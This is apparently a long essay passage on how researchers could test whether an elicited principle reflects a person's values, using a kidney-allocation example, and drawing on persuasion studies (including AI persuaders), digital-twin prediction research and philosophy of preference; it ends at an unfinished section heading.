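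In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to disapprove, meaning they believed both that the act was harmless and that harmless acts could not be wrong. Only 14 of 53 students met both conditions. Four of these had disapproved, though one explained that he had only been describing the usual norm. Of the other three, one changed her judgement, one gave up the rule about harmless acts, and one kept both and could not or would not resolve the conflict. The paper gives the rate of dumbfounding as 1 in 53, but only three people could have been dumbfounded. The figure therefore mostly reflects how few people disapprove without a reason, and is almost no evidence about how such people respond to argument.

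Researchers also dispute whether the students' reasons influenced their judgements. *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020) argues that endorsing a reason is not enough to show that it guided the judgement, a familiar problem in research on self-report. However, Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, found that people judged such acts to be more wrong when the researchers pointed to harm that might have resulted. At least some of the disapproval therefore seems to depend on beliefs about harm.

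The researchers should find out whether Ana believes what the objection assumes. If she thinks doctors routinely underestimate how long older patients will live, a comparison of 20 years with six may not move her, and the researchers would be wrong to call her stubborn. They should also give more weight to her judgements than to the reasons she gives under pressure, since the students kept their judgements and beliefs while disowning their reasons.

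Reasons had little effect in ordinary dilemmas either. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, had people choose between two options in a moral dilemma and then read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both. People who read only opposing reasons changed their decisions slightly more often than people who read only supporting ones. In all three groups, people were more likely to keep their first decision than to change it.

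Later work by Stanley and others found the same resistance on political questions. Participants rated reasons for their own side more favourably, even after the researchers accounted for participants' prior knowledge and how new the reasons were to them. In many cases, people who kept their position became more confident after reading many reasons for both sides. The researchers attribute this to motivated bias. They may be right, but the ratings alone can't show that a participant is biased, because someone who chose an option when the reasons for it seemed better will rate those reasons higher when she sees them again.

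Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that persuasive information moves everyone in the same direction by about the same amount. Both findings can be true, because a person's values can shift without changing her decision. Suppose the objection lowers the value Ana puts on a year gained from 1.5 years of waiting to 1.2. If one patient would gain three more years than another but has waited four fewer, her choice flips, because the extra years were worth 4.5 years of waiting and are now worth 3.6. If that patient has waited only two fewer, her choice stays the same. A test made up of easy pairs would therefore show no change, even though the weight had fallen by a fifth. The researchers should include many nearly balanced pairs and refit the weights after each objection.

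Teaching can visibly change what people do. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article, could watch a video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. In campus receipts for 495 of the students, the share of meals containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

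This is a good model for Ana's test because it had a proper control group and didn't rely only on what students said. But it could not separate the effect of the argument from the influence of teaching assistants and classmates. In a follow-up study, adding a film of factory farms made no detectable difference to students' opinions, which is some evidence that upsetting images were not the main cause. Even in the original study, most meals that had contained meat before presumably still did.

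### Stubborn people and skilled speakers

Even with a control group, the test's results are ambiguous. Ana may keep her judgements because she has already thought about older patients and has a good answer to the objection, or because she never concedes an argument. She may change them because the objection is sound, or because the person who presented it is persuasive.

Persistence is weak evidence that a judgement is well grounded, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose people keep 90% of their well-grounded judgements after hearing objections, and 80% of their poorly grounded ones. If we start at even odds that Ana's judgement is well grounded, its survival raises the probability to only 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80), or about 53%. If she abandons it, the probability falls to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20), or about 33%. A change is therefore more informative than persistence, but only if well-grounded judgements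 survive better than poorly grounded ones. If a gifted speaker could get people to drop 30% of both kinds, Ana's change of mind would not be evidence about whether her judgement was well grounded.

Pride may make persistence even weaker evidence. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* notes that people see moral decisions as more committal and less flexible than other decisions. It suggests that someone who reversed their view of capital punishment overnight without a good reason would probably be criticized. Ordering pasta one day and pizza the next would not draw that criticism. Ana may stand by her earlier answers partly to avoid looking inconsistent, so letting her answer in private may help.

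*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) contains the best recent measurements of how much persuasive skill can shift people's views. In the main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted about a nonpolitical topic. The persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose which policies to argue for, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

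| Persuader | Shift in agreement beyond the control group (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| Language models | about 13 |

The best persuaders moved people almost three times as far as the worst on the same set of policies. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to a language model, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. If Ana abandons her principle after hearing from one of these models, she might have kept it after hearing the same case from a neighbour.

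The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues made them write messages of human length at human speed, they made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the 13 groups compared, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. This doesn't prove that the additional claims made the models more persuasive, because 13 groups are not many and slowing the models down changes more than the number of claims. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05), which is a more direct problem for Ana's test.

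*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested moral judgements more like Ana's. On a nine-point scale, 53 participants rated the immorality of acts such as promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 who returned after two weeks, ratings in the lenient condition fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and to 6.8 at the follow-up. Among the 26 people with results for the strict condition, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of acts that participants had not discussed in moral terms barely changed.

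These results need some caution because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and unusually high or low ratings tend to drift that way when people rate again. The control acts started close to the middle on average, so upward and downward drift among them could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. A study in which the chatbot pushed some ratings away from the middle would still be more convincing.

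A language model may affect people's values even when it isn't arguing for anything. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (September 2026), Rahman, Sadek and Desai had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas that set personal interests against obligations to others. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything or advocating any values. After each piece of advice, everyone completed part of Schwartz's values questionnaire.

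On a six-point scale, people who had talked to a model moved 0.31–0.43 points (0.37–0.51 standard deviations) further towards personal interests than the readers did. This difference came mostly from higher scores on self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement and power. By the next dilemma, in the same session but without a model, the difference was close to zero. People's ratings of the models did not predict how far they had moved.

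The conversations also took a few minutes longer than reading the summary, so the extra time to think may explain part of the effect. Whatever the cause, if Ana had discussed the objection with a chatbot and judged the pairs right afterwards, her answers might have reflected a mood that lasted a quarter of an hour, so it is safer to give her a fixed text.

### Making the test harder to fool

To guard against one-sided persuasion, the researchers could give Ana the best case on both sides. Given what Hackenburg and colleagues found, the two texts should at least match in length and number of factual claims, and someone should check the claims. Texts matched this way may still differ in strength. The researchers could test them on other people first and keep only pairs that change readers' views by the same amount, but this would handicap whichever side has the better argument. Reading both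 sides also does little to reduce dogmatism, since many people in Stanley's research became more confident after doing so.

Comprehension checks help show whether Ana kept her view because she skimmed the objection. She could restate it in her own words until someone who believes it accepts her version, and say which of its factual claims she doubts. If she can do both and still keeps her view, inattention is a poor explanation. But she may have understood the objection and given it no weight. Restating an argument can also persuade people, so the control group should restate its text about canals.

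To test whether an objection's content or the presenter's skill changes people's minds, the researchers could present the same objection through a plain summary, an ordinary volunteer, a debater and a language model. Each participant would get one source at random, because the objection is new to them only once. If the plain summary moves people nearly as far as the language model does, the content probably matters most. If only the model moves them, its skill or the number of claims it makes is the more likely cause. The model may also have explained the objection better, in which case Ana would have been right to respond to the better explanation. The comparison only measures effects across the group, so it can't show why Ana changed.

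Delayed retests catch shifts that fade, but how long to wait depends on the kind of influence. The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured disappeared within one task, while the one Teng and colleagues measured remained after two weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the effect of the language models had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Researchers who retest after three or four weeks could therefore mistake much temporary persuasion for lasting change.

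Fading is ambiguous too. Ana might return to her old answers because the argument looked weak once the speaker had gone, or because she forgot a good argument. To help tell these apart, half of the volunteers could read a plain one-sentence reminder just before the delayed retest, such as "ranking by years gained means that older patients usually lose". If the shift comes back among those who read it, forgetting was probably the cause.

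The most useful repair is to check whether the change follows the content of the argument, because this can be done with one person. Ana made seven changes on the pairs with a younger patient and almost none elsewhere, which fits the objection she read. If she had moved away from years gained by the same amount in all three sets, including the pairs where her principle favoured the older patient, she might just have been backing away from a criticised principle. But she could also have reasonably decided that a rule that is unfair to older patients should count for less everywhere. The check also doesn't show whether the argument was good. If the text had falsely claimed that 70-year-olds gain as many years from a kidney as 35-year-olds, and Ana had believed it, her changes would have followed its content just as closely.

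All of these repairs still require someone to select the arguments. Some theories define a person's values as what she would accept after ideal reflection, but Ana can read only a few pages in an afternoon, and whoever picks them decides which parts of her view are challenged. A transplant surgeon, a disability campaigner and an economist would each give her different arguments. A language model could produce a hundred objections, but somebody would still have to rank them, and its list may be skewed towards objections that are common in its training data. Ana could choose for herself, but she would probably pick objections she already knows how to answer.

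Having committed supporters of each rival view write their own best case would help, as would publishing the texts before the test so that critics can point out what is missing. Different volunteers could also receive different random selections from a large pool of counterarguments. If the principle persists across nearly all the selections, it matters less who chose any one set. But someone has to decide which views get a supporter, and the pool will not include objections that nobody involved has thought of.

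## Prediction of later choices

The earlier tests mostly compared Ana's answers with one another, but in the last one the researchers use her principle to forecast choices she hasn't made yet. This tests predictive validity, which is how well an elicited value forecasts choices that were not used to infer it. Even a wrong principle can forecast well, because someone who knows nothing about Ana can still guess most of her choices.

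### Fixing the forecast in advance

The researchers first have to decide exactly what the principle predicts, because it doesn't determine a choice for every pair of patients. If one patient would gain four more years than another but has waited five years less, either choice fits the principle. So the researchers use Ana's first 60 answers to estimate an exchange rate, say 1.5 years of waiting for each year gained, and write down a prediction for every new pair before she sees it. Otherwise, they could interpret the unclear cases afterwards to fit her answers.

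A language model could make the forecasts from the sentence alone, but it would probably fill the gaps with general assumptions about what people choose. The researchers can measure what the sentence contributes by having the same model forecast the same pairs without it.

They should also hide the principle from the person until all the new choices are made. Ana read her principle in the first session, so her score may be too high.

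The easiest way to test the principle on new choices is to hold back some of the choices already collected. The program infers the principle from 40 of the 60 pairs and predicts Ana's answers to the other 20, which can reveal that the principle fits only the answers it came from. But youth and years gained go together in the held-out pairs, just as they do in the other 40, so the test can't show which one matters to Ana. The researchers can avoid this by writing new pairs that separate the two and showing them to her a few weeks later, though her answers will still be hypothetical and a careless one will harm nobody. Votes on a real transplant committee have consequences, but colleagues and rules also influence them, and the patients' files are much longer.

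A prediction score should be compared with baselines, which are predictions made without the elicited value. When each choice is between two options, random guessing is right about half the time. A tougher baseline predicts that a person will choose whatever most other participants chose. Another uses only facts such as the person's age, education and politics. If the elicited value doesn't predict choices better than these baselines, it has added no predictive information.

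### Thirty out of forty

Suppose the principle correctly forecasts 30 of Ana's choices on 40 new pairs, and the majority answer correctly forecasts 28. That difference could easily be due to chance. Only the pairs on which the two forecasts disagree can show which is better, because on the rest they are right or wrong together. If they disagree on ten pairs, the principle is right on six and the majority answer on four. A fair coin would land heads at least six times in ten tosses 38% of the time. Even if they disagree on only two pairs, the most favourable case for the principle, it would be right on both by chance a quarter of the time.

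If the two forecasts still disagreed on a quarter of the pairs, and the principle was still right in six of every ten disagreements, the researchers would need nearly 800 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need about 200 if they used only pairs on which the forecasts disagree. Her score on those pairs would show whether the principle beats the majority, but not how well it does on ordinary pairs.

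Ana's own inconsistency limits how high any score can go. Her retest suggested that a perfect predictor would match about 92% of her answers. Dividing by this ceiling raises the principle's score from 75% to 82% and the majority's from 70% to 76%. The rescaled scores are fairer to both, but the gap between them is still a matter of two pairs. It is more informative to ask how much of the possible improvement over the majority the principle achieved:

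(75 − 70) / (92 − 70) ≈ 23%.

Even this figure is very rough, because both the gain and the ceiling come from so few pairs.

Many studies instead divide the model's accuracy by the person's retest agreement. As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains, a score of 1.0 then means that the model matches a person's answers as often as the person repeats them two weeks later. Ana's retest agreement was 85%, so her principle would score 88% on this scale, only six points more than the majority answer, which would score 82%. A perfect predictor would score 108%.

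### How well digital twins predict people

The best-known normalized accuracy results come from digital twins, language models that answer questions as a particular person would, using a record of what that person has said. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou et al., 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person. It matched the person's own answers 68.85% of the time. People repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time after two weeks, which gives a normalized accuracy of 0.85.

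Models given only people's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the two-hour interview closed about half of the gap between demographics and people's own consistency. The abstract of a later revision of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* reports 83% for interviews, 82% for surveys, 86% for both together and 74% for demographics, which reduces the interview's advantage over demographics from 14 points to nine.

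Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built digital twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to hundreds of questions about personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The twins predicted answers to held-out questions with 71.72% accuracy, about 88% of the 81.72% accuracy with which people matched their own earlier answers on a retest. But the scoring gave partial credit for near misses, and random guessing scored 59.17%, or 72% of the retest figure. The twins closed a little over half of the gap between random guessing and retest accuracy.

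*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used tougher baselines than random guessing to test digital twins on 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, for which the original participants returned. Twins given a person's full record reached an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only demographics, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The gain over demographics was not statistically significant. Results changed little with other models, including newer ones.

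The full record did help the twins tell people apart. Across participants, the twins' answers correlated with the real ones at about 0.20 on average, compared with 0.145 using demographics alone. Peng and colleagues give an example of how this can happen without better accuracy. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins based on the full record might answer 3 and 5. Both sets of answers are one point off for each person, but only the second puts the two people in the right order. Twins based on the full record might therefore help researchers find out which volunteers care most about waiting time, but they would not help anyone predict how a particular person will vote.

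The twins' answers were also closer to those of the model that knew nothing about the people being imitated (an average difference of 17.5% of the scale) than to those people's own answers (25.2%). So the twins' answers seem to have come mostly from the model's general idea of how people answer. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) also points out that accuracy on held-out answers does not show how many human answers a twin could replace.

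### An hour of interview and 25 dilemmas

Values are harder to study this way than survey attitudes. The most relevant evidence comes from Su, Liu and Hu's *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), in which 46 adults typed answers to a language model for about an hour. The interview had ten open questions on topics such as fears, decisions and conflicts between values, followed by three to five questions based on what the person had said. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas, such as what to do about a friend who repeatedly cancels. Most dilemmas had three or four options. The study tested how well GPT-5 could predict each person's dilemma answers from different parts of the interview.

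| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The majority answer among the other participants | 0.407 |
| GPT-5 with the full transcript | 0.400 |
| GPT-5 with the ten main questions and answers | 0.395 |
| GPT-5 with no information about the person | 0.392 |
| GPT-5 with the interviewer's summary | 0.388 |

None of the interview material reliably beat either baseline. The 95% confidence interval for the full transcript's gain over no information runs from −2.4 to +4.1 percentage points, so a modest benefit is possible. Tailoring the follow-up questions made no clear difference either. For the 26 participants who also answered four standard follow-ups, accuracy was 0.402 with the tailored questions and 0.394 with the standard ones.

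Su and colleagues had a model from another company examine why GPT-5's 453 wrong predictions on the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas had failed. For 85% of these errors, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. In the other 15%, GPT-5 had overlooked or misused relevant evidence. Knowing the answers could have biased this audit, so the same model also examined all the transcripts without seeing any answers or predictions. It found relevant evidence, mostly weak, for 52% of the choices. For those choices, the evidence favoured the option the person actually chose 35% of the time, while the majority answer was right 48% of the time.

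The interviews were still informative about personality. Participants reported their Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 in a popular classification, and GPT-5 made two guesses at it. Adding the follow-ups raised the share of participants whose type it guessed correctly from 33% to 54%. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal people's traits but not the policies they use to make decisions. For example, someone may describe herself as loyal and conflict-averse without revealing whether she would drop a friend who keeps cancelling.

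This conclusion fits the data, but the sample was only 46 people, 36 of them in their twenties. Language models did both audits, and no human settled the doubtful cases, although a second model largely agreed with the first. Participants answered hypothetical dilemmas soon after the interview, so the study does not directly test prediction of later or real choices. If anything, the short gap should have made prediction easier, since people had little time to change their minds.

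The biggest gap is the lack of a retest, which leaves the highest achievable prediction accuracy unknown. Five pairs of dilemmas posed the same trade-off in different settings, and participants took the same stance on both only 33% of the time. Some of the changes in setting may have mattered to them, but if people's answers are this unstable, even a perfect description of their values might not predict their choices much better than guessing the majority answer.

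These results probably differ from those of Park and colleagues largely because the studies predicted different things. A life story touches on many of the attitudes in a social survey. Somebody who tells an interviewer that her church is the centre of her life has nearly answered several survey questions. Peng and colleagues note that the transcripts are not public, which makes it hard to judge how much the interviews and the survey overlap.

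Ana's principle is more likely than an interview to predict her later decisions of the same kind, because it comes from 60 such decisions. But it would presumably do little to help predict how she would respond to a friend who keeps cancelling.

### Separating a value from its companions

A good score does not rule out the mistake that has been possible since Ana's first session. Suppose a rival principle is that she favours younger patients. On 28 of the 40 new pairs, both principles predict the same choice, and that prediction is right for 24 pairs. On the other 12 pairs, they predict different choices, and each is right six times. Both principles therefore score 30 out of 40.

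More pairs of the same kind won't help much. In the weighted sum, let x₁ stand for years gained and x₂ for youth. In the extreme case where the two always rise and fall together, x₂ = x₁ and the model becomes

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)x₁.

Ana's choices then show the sum of the two weights but not the size of each. A program could put all the weight on years gained, or all of it on youth, and predict her choices equally well.

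Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, studied this problem in language models. They first showed a model an imaginary user's choices in which a value always came with an unrelated surface feature. For example, the user might consistently prefer an AI assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. They then swapped the features, so the model had to predict whether the user would prefer a harm-avoiding assistant that writes informally or a justice-promoting one that writes formally. If the model picked the harm-avoiding assistant, it had generalized from the user's values rather than from the writing style.

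Nine models released in 2024 and 2025 followed the user's value only 30% of the time on average. Showing them 40 examples instead of five made no meaningful difference, and explicitly telling them to follow the value raised the rate only to 33%. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told human volunteers which value a user held, the volunteers predicted that the user would choose the matching option 91% of the time, so the scenarios did express the intended values clearly.

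The users were imaginary and their choices fitted both explanations perfectly, so the 30% is not an error rate. A person who saw the same examples might also have noticed the writing style first. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value is not always reasonable and that real features rarely overlap so completely. Newer models may also behave differently. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a language model reading Ana's choices will pick out the value instead of whatever accompanies it.

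With a real person, the researchers can find out which explanation is right. They show Ana 20 pairs in which both patients have waited equally long but the older one would gain more years. Her principle predicts that she will choose the older patient every time, and the rival predicts that she will choose the younger. If Ana chooses the older patient in only five pairs, that is strong evidence against the principle, since choosing at random would produce five or fewer only about 2% of the time. The researchers could then replace it with the rival, but they would need to test the rival on new pairs, including some that separate youth from things that go with it, such as having small children.

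### From stated values to behaviour

*Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) goes beyond choices on a screen by comparing people's scores on Schwartz's ten values with how often they did things that express each value. Tradition and stimulation were strongly related to behaviour, while benevolence, security, conformity and achievement were only weakly related. When people reported their own behaviour, the correlations ran from roughly 0.3 to above 0.6. They were generally lower when a partner or peer reported it, so some of the agreement probably came from people rating both their own values and their own behaviour.

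A correlation of 0.3 predicts one person's behaviour poorly. If both scores are normally distributed, someone who is above the median on a value has about a 60% chance of being above the median on the matching behaviour. At 0.6, the chance is about 70%. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms weaken some of the correlations between values and behaviour. Most people help their friends because others expect it, whatever they think of benevolence, so their helping is weaker evidence of their values.

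Questions about a specific act predict that act much better than general questions do. In a 1979 study, Davidson and Jaccard asked women about their attitudes and recorded two years later whether they had used birth control pills. General attitudes to birth control correlated with pill use at only 0.08, while attitudes to using the pill during those two years correlated at 0.57. So a failed prediction may only show that the elicited value was too general to predict the act in question.

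### Imagined and real choices

Choices without consequences can also mislead. People often tell economists they would pay more for something than they really pay. In a review of 28 studies, Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) found that the median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35. This overstatement need not ruin prediction, because if everyone exaggerated by 35%, their answers would still show who would pay the most.

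*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested whether answers to hypothetical moral dilemmas predict what people do when they believe the choice is real. Participants first answered a set of traditional trolley-style dilemmas. They later stood in front of two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The researchers told them that a machine would soon give the five mice a painful but harmless shock unless they pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the participants did not know that. About 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of people who only imagined the situation. Participants' answers to the earlier dilemmas did not significantly predict who would press.

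In one reply to these results, Evans and Brandt (2019) reanalysed the data and argued that the data did not show that the traditional dilemmas predicted the real decision any worse than they predicted the imagined one. In another, Plunkett and Greene (2019) argued that Bostyn and colleagues had overlooked evidence linking dilemma answers to behaviour, and that the main use of trolley dilemmas is to study how people think, not to predict what they will do.

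These replies weaken the case against hypothetical choices in general. The traditional dilemmas were mostly about killing people, which is very different from shocking a mouse, and a single button press is a noisy measure. Different people faced the real and the imagined mice, so the experiment can't show how well someone's answer predicts her own behaviour in the same case. It does show that a group's answers can shift by 18 percentage points when the choice seems real. That would be enough to make Ana's exchange rate wrong even if she still cared more about years gained.

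Park and colleagues included economic games that paid participants real money. On average, the interview-based models made errors in these games about as large as those of models given only demographics or a short self-description. The interview-based models had done better than the others on survey questions.

Nobody should experiment with the allocation of real kidneys, so the researchers need a substitute choice. They could give Ana £100 to divide between a charity that saves as many years of life as possible and one that supports people who have been on dialysis for years, then pay out the money as she decides. This would test a related value, and her opinion of the charities would also affect how she divided the money. If she later joins a transplant committee, they could compare her votes with forecasts they had sealed in advance. Such votes would be few and hard to interpret, but they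 would be exactly the kind of decision the principle is about.

### Good forecasts that miss the value

A principle can predict every real vote and still misdescribe what the voter values. Suppose the hospital's policy gives the kidney to whoever has waited longest unless there is a medical reason not to. Ana disagrees with the policy but follows it. A program that infers from her votes that she puts waiting first will predict nearly all of them but be wrong about her values. The researchers would learn more from cases the policy leaves open, or from her vote on whether to change the policy.

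Habit can have the same effect. Someone who has come to believe that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong may keep ordering it, and her past orders may predict her next one better than anything she sincerely says about animals. A sudden change in routine, such as a new canteen with a different menu, can show whether the old pattern was more than habit. She may also fail to live up to her values, which is a problem for theories that define values by choices.

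Demographics are harder to rule out, because people of the same age or religion often do share values. A correct forecast based on Ana's age and politics may also be right about her values, but it doesn't show that the program learned them from her answers. The researchers could forecast her choices with principles that the program wrote for other volunteers of similar age and background. If those principles match 29 of her 40 choices on average and her own principle matches 30, it contains little that is specific to her. The researchers should still keep her principle if it is accurate, but they shouldn't claim that they needed 60 questions to find it.

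### Forecasts that come true because people hear them

A person who has seen the principle elicited from her may start to follow it. In a 1980 study by the psychologist Steven Sherman, researchers phoned people and asked whether they would spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity if asked. Nearly half predicted that they would. When the request came a few days later, 31% of them agreed, compared with 4% of people who had not made a prediction. People overestimated their willingness to help, but making the prediction seems to have made them more likely to agree. Later research has found much smaller effects on average, so this result is probably an extreme case.

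Ana may likewise remember the principle she read when a pair is nearly balanced, and choose accordingly. If remembering it changed her choice on even three of the 40 pairs, the principle would otherwise have matched only 27 of her choices, one fewer than the majority answer did.

A program that recommends a patient before each vote would keep recreating the problem. If Ana usually accepts the recommendation, her votes will match the principle behind it, and refitting the program to those votes will make the principle look even better. The hospital could leave out the recommendation in a random sample of cases and score the forecasts only on those.

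The researchers can measure the effect of reading a principle by dividing new volunteers into three groups. People in the first group read no principle, those in the second read the one the program wrote for them, and those in the third read one it wrote for somebody else. Suppose people's choices match their own principle 75% of the time when they haven't read it and 83% when they have. If reading somebody else's principle also raises the match with that principle by about eight points, people are following whatever description they receive. If it has no effect, they may be recognizing something true in their own.

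Some volunteers may think carefully about the principle and decide to live by it. Their later choices would then be good evidence of what they value now, but not of whether the program described them correctly when it wrote the principle.

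## What each test assumes a person's values are

Suppose Ana joins the transplant committee and her principle predicts nearly all of her votes, but she says she votes that way out of habit and wishes she didn't. Some philosophers would say the principle still describes her values, and others that it describes only a habit. Observing more votes wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about what a value is, not about how she votes. The definition they choose affects how much each of the five tests is worth.

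### Patterns of choice

On the simplest account, Ana's values are just the choices she makes or would make. If she prefers giving the kidney to one patient, that means only that she would pick that patient if both were available. Economists call this revealed preference. Dietrich and List (2012) call the view behind it behaviourism, which treats preferences and beliefs as just ways of redescribing behaviour. They reject it and defend mentalism, which treats preferences and beliefs as real but unobservable, like electrons.

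The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows what the chooser believed. If Ana votes for the second patient because she wrongly thinks the first has left the waiting list, her vote doesn't show that she prefers the second. Hausman takes a preference to be a ranking in the person's mind that takes into account everything she considers relevant. Motives cause a similar problem. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) gives the example of someone who joins a riot against the government. His choice shows that he would rather riot than not, but he may have joined only because he thought it dangerous to stay on the sidelines. Ana may likewise vote with the chair to avoid an argument.

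Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts the point about beliefs but thinks it weakens the theory only slightly. Researchers can describe the options as Ana saw them and say that she chose the second patient from a list that, as far as she knew, didn't include the first. Thoma calls this a limited mentalism because it includes Ana's beliefs about her options but still treats her preference as a fact about choice.

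A later paper, *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma, 2021), gives a positive reason for leaving mental states out of decision theory. People choose from habit, impulse, duty or long deliberation, and a theory of consistent choice covers all of these without having to identify which one led to a given choice. Thoma also argues that the preferences in formal models are too detailed to be mental states. Someone may want coffee, but she probably has no attitude to drinking coffee on a morning when she isn't running late and there is enough left for her flatmate. The broader attitudes that explain her behaviour have to be inferred from its overall pattern.

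This is a good defence of how economists use the word "preference", but it supports Ana's principle less. On Thoma's view, Ana's 60 choices show her preferences among particular patients, and "years of life gained outweigh years waited" is a further guess about the attitude behind them. Someone could accept revealed preference and still think the program had inferred the wrong attitude.

### Wants corrected by information

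People often have desires that they would drop if they knew more. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) mentions a thirsty person who no longer wants a drink after learning that it is poison. Losing the desire seems to be an improvement, which suggests considering what people would want if they were better informed, rather than what they want now.

*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published 1989) proposes that something is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, valuing something means wanting to want it, and conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as possible.

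Peter Railton's version adds an adviser, A+, who is an actual person, A, given complete information about himself and his situation and unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. The crucial step is to ask what A+ "would want his nonidealized self A to want", a phrase quoted in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Metapsychology's review of Railton's essays. Asking what A+ would want for A, rather than for himself, matters because their needs differ. For example, A+ has no use for a second medical opinion but may well want A to get one.

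Lewis and Railton were mainly explaining what is valuable, or good for someone, rather than what a person values. To use their idea here, we have to assume that Ana's values about kidneys are the ones she would want to guide her if she fully understood dialysis, transplants and the patients' lives.

But if Ana's wants are what make something her value, why correct them? The philosopher David Enoch compares this to changing a watch's battery, which makes sense only because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information helps a person form a desire about the real option instead of a mistaken picture of it. Someone might rinse her mouth between ice cream flavours to find out which she likes best, without thinking that any flavour is best apart from her liking it.

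Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises the harder problem that choosing between lives can mean choosing between the different people we would become. Norlin (1995) sets out the argument in a review. To appreciate a life of close attention to other people, the adviser needs sensibilities that a more obtuse life would have stifled. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might have no character of her own on which to base a preference. Even if such an adviser could exist, a person without much empathy might not care what an empathetic adviser wanted for her.

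Norlin replies that these objections only work against full information, and that we could instead ask what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. Rosati's second complaint assumes that something can be good for a person only if she is able to care about it, and Sarch (2010) attacks that assumption. Sarch may be right about what is good for someone, but it would be odd to say that Ana values something she cannot care about, so Norlin's more modest version is the better candidate for an account of her values.

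### Standing behind a desire

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* describes an addict who craves a drug and hates the craving. He wants to take the drug, but he also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt argues that the addict has made this desire more truly his own, so when he gives in he can say that the craving moved him against his will. On this account, people's values are among the desires they identify with.

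Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should represent the whole person. He distinguished what people judge worth doing from what happens to motivate them. A squash player who has just lost badly may want to hit his opponent with the racket without seeing any value in doing so. Frankfurt later answered that a person doesn't have to keep adding desires about desires if she is wholehearted, meaning that she is satisfied with the desire when she considers it and has no wish to change it.

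Michael Bratman argues that a person's policies have more authority than her passing wishes to represent what she values, because policies organize her life over time. For example, Ana might have a policy of treating years of life gained as a strong reason when she decides who gets a kidney. This policy keeps her decisions in March consistent with those in June and lets her colleagues know what to expect. Because people can keep following plans they no longer care about, Bratman adds that a policy has this authority only if it doesn't conflict with the person's other policies.

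This account makes the person's own stance central, which is awkward for tests that deliberately leave out her endorsement. But if Ana stands behind a desire, that should show in what she plans, regrets and tries to change, not only in her telling a researcher that a sentence sounds right.

### Answers made to order

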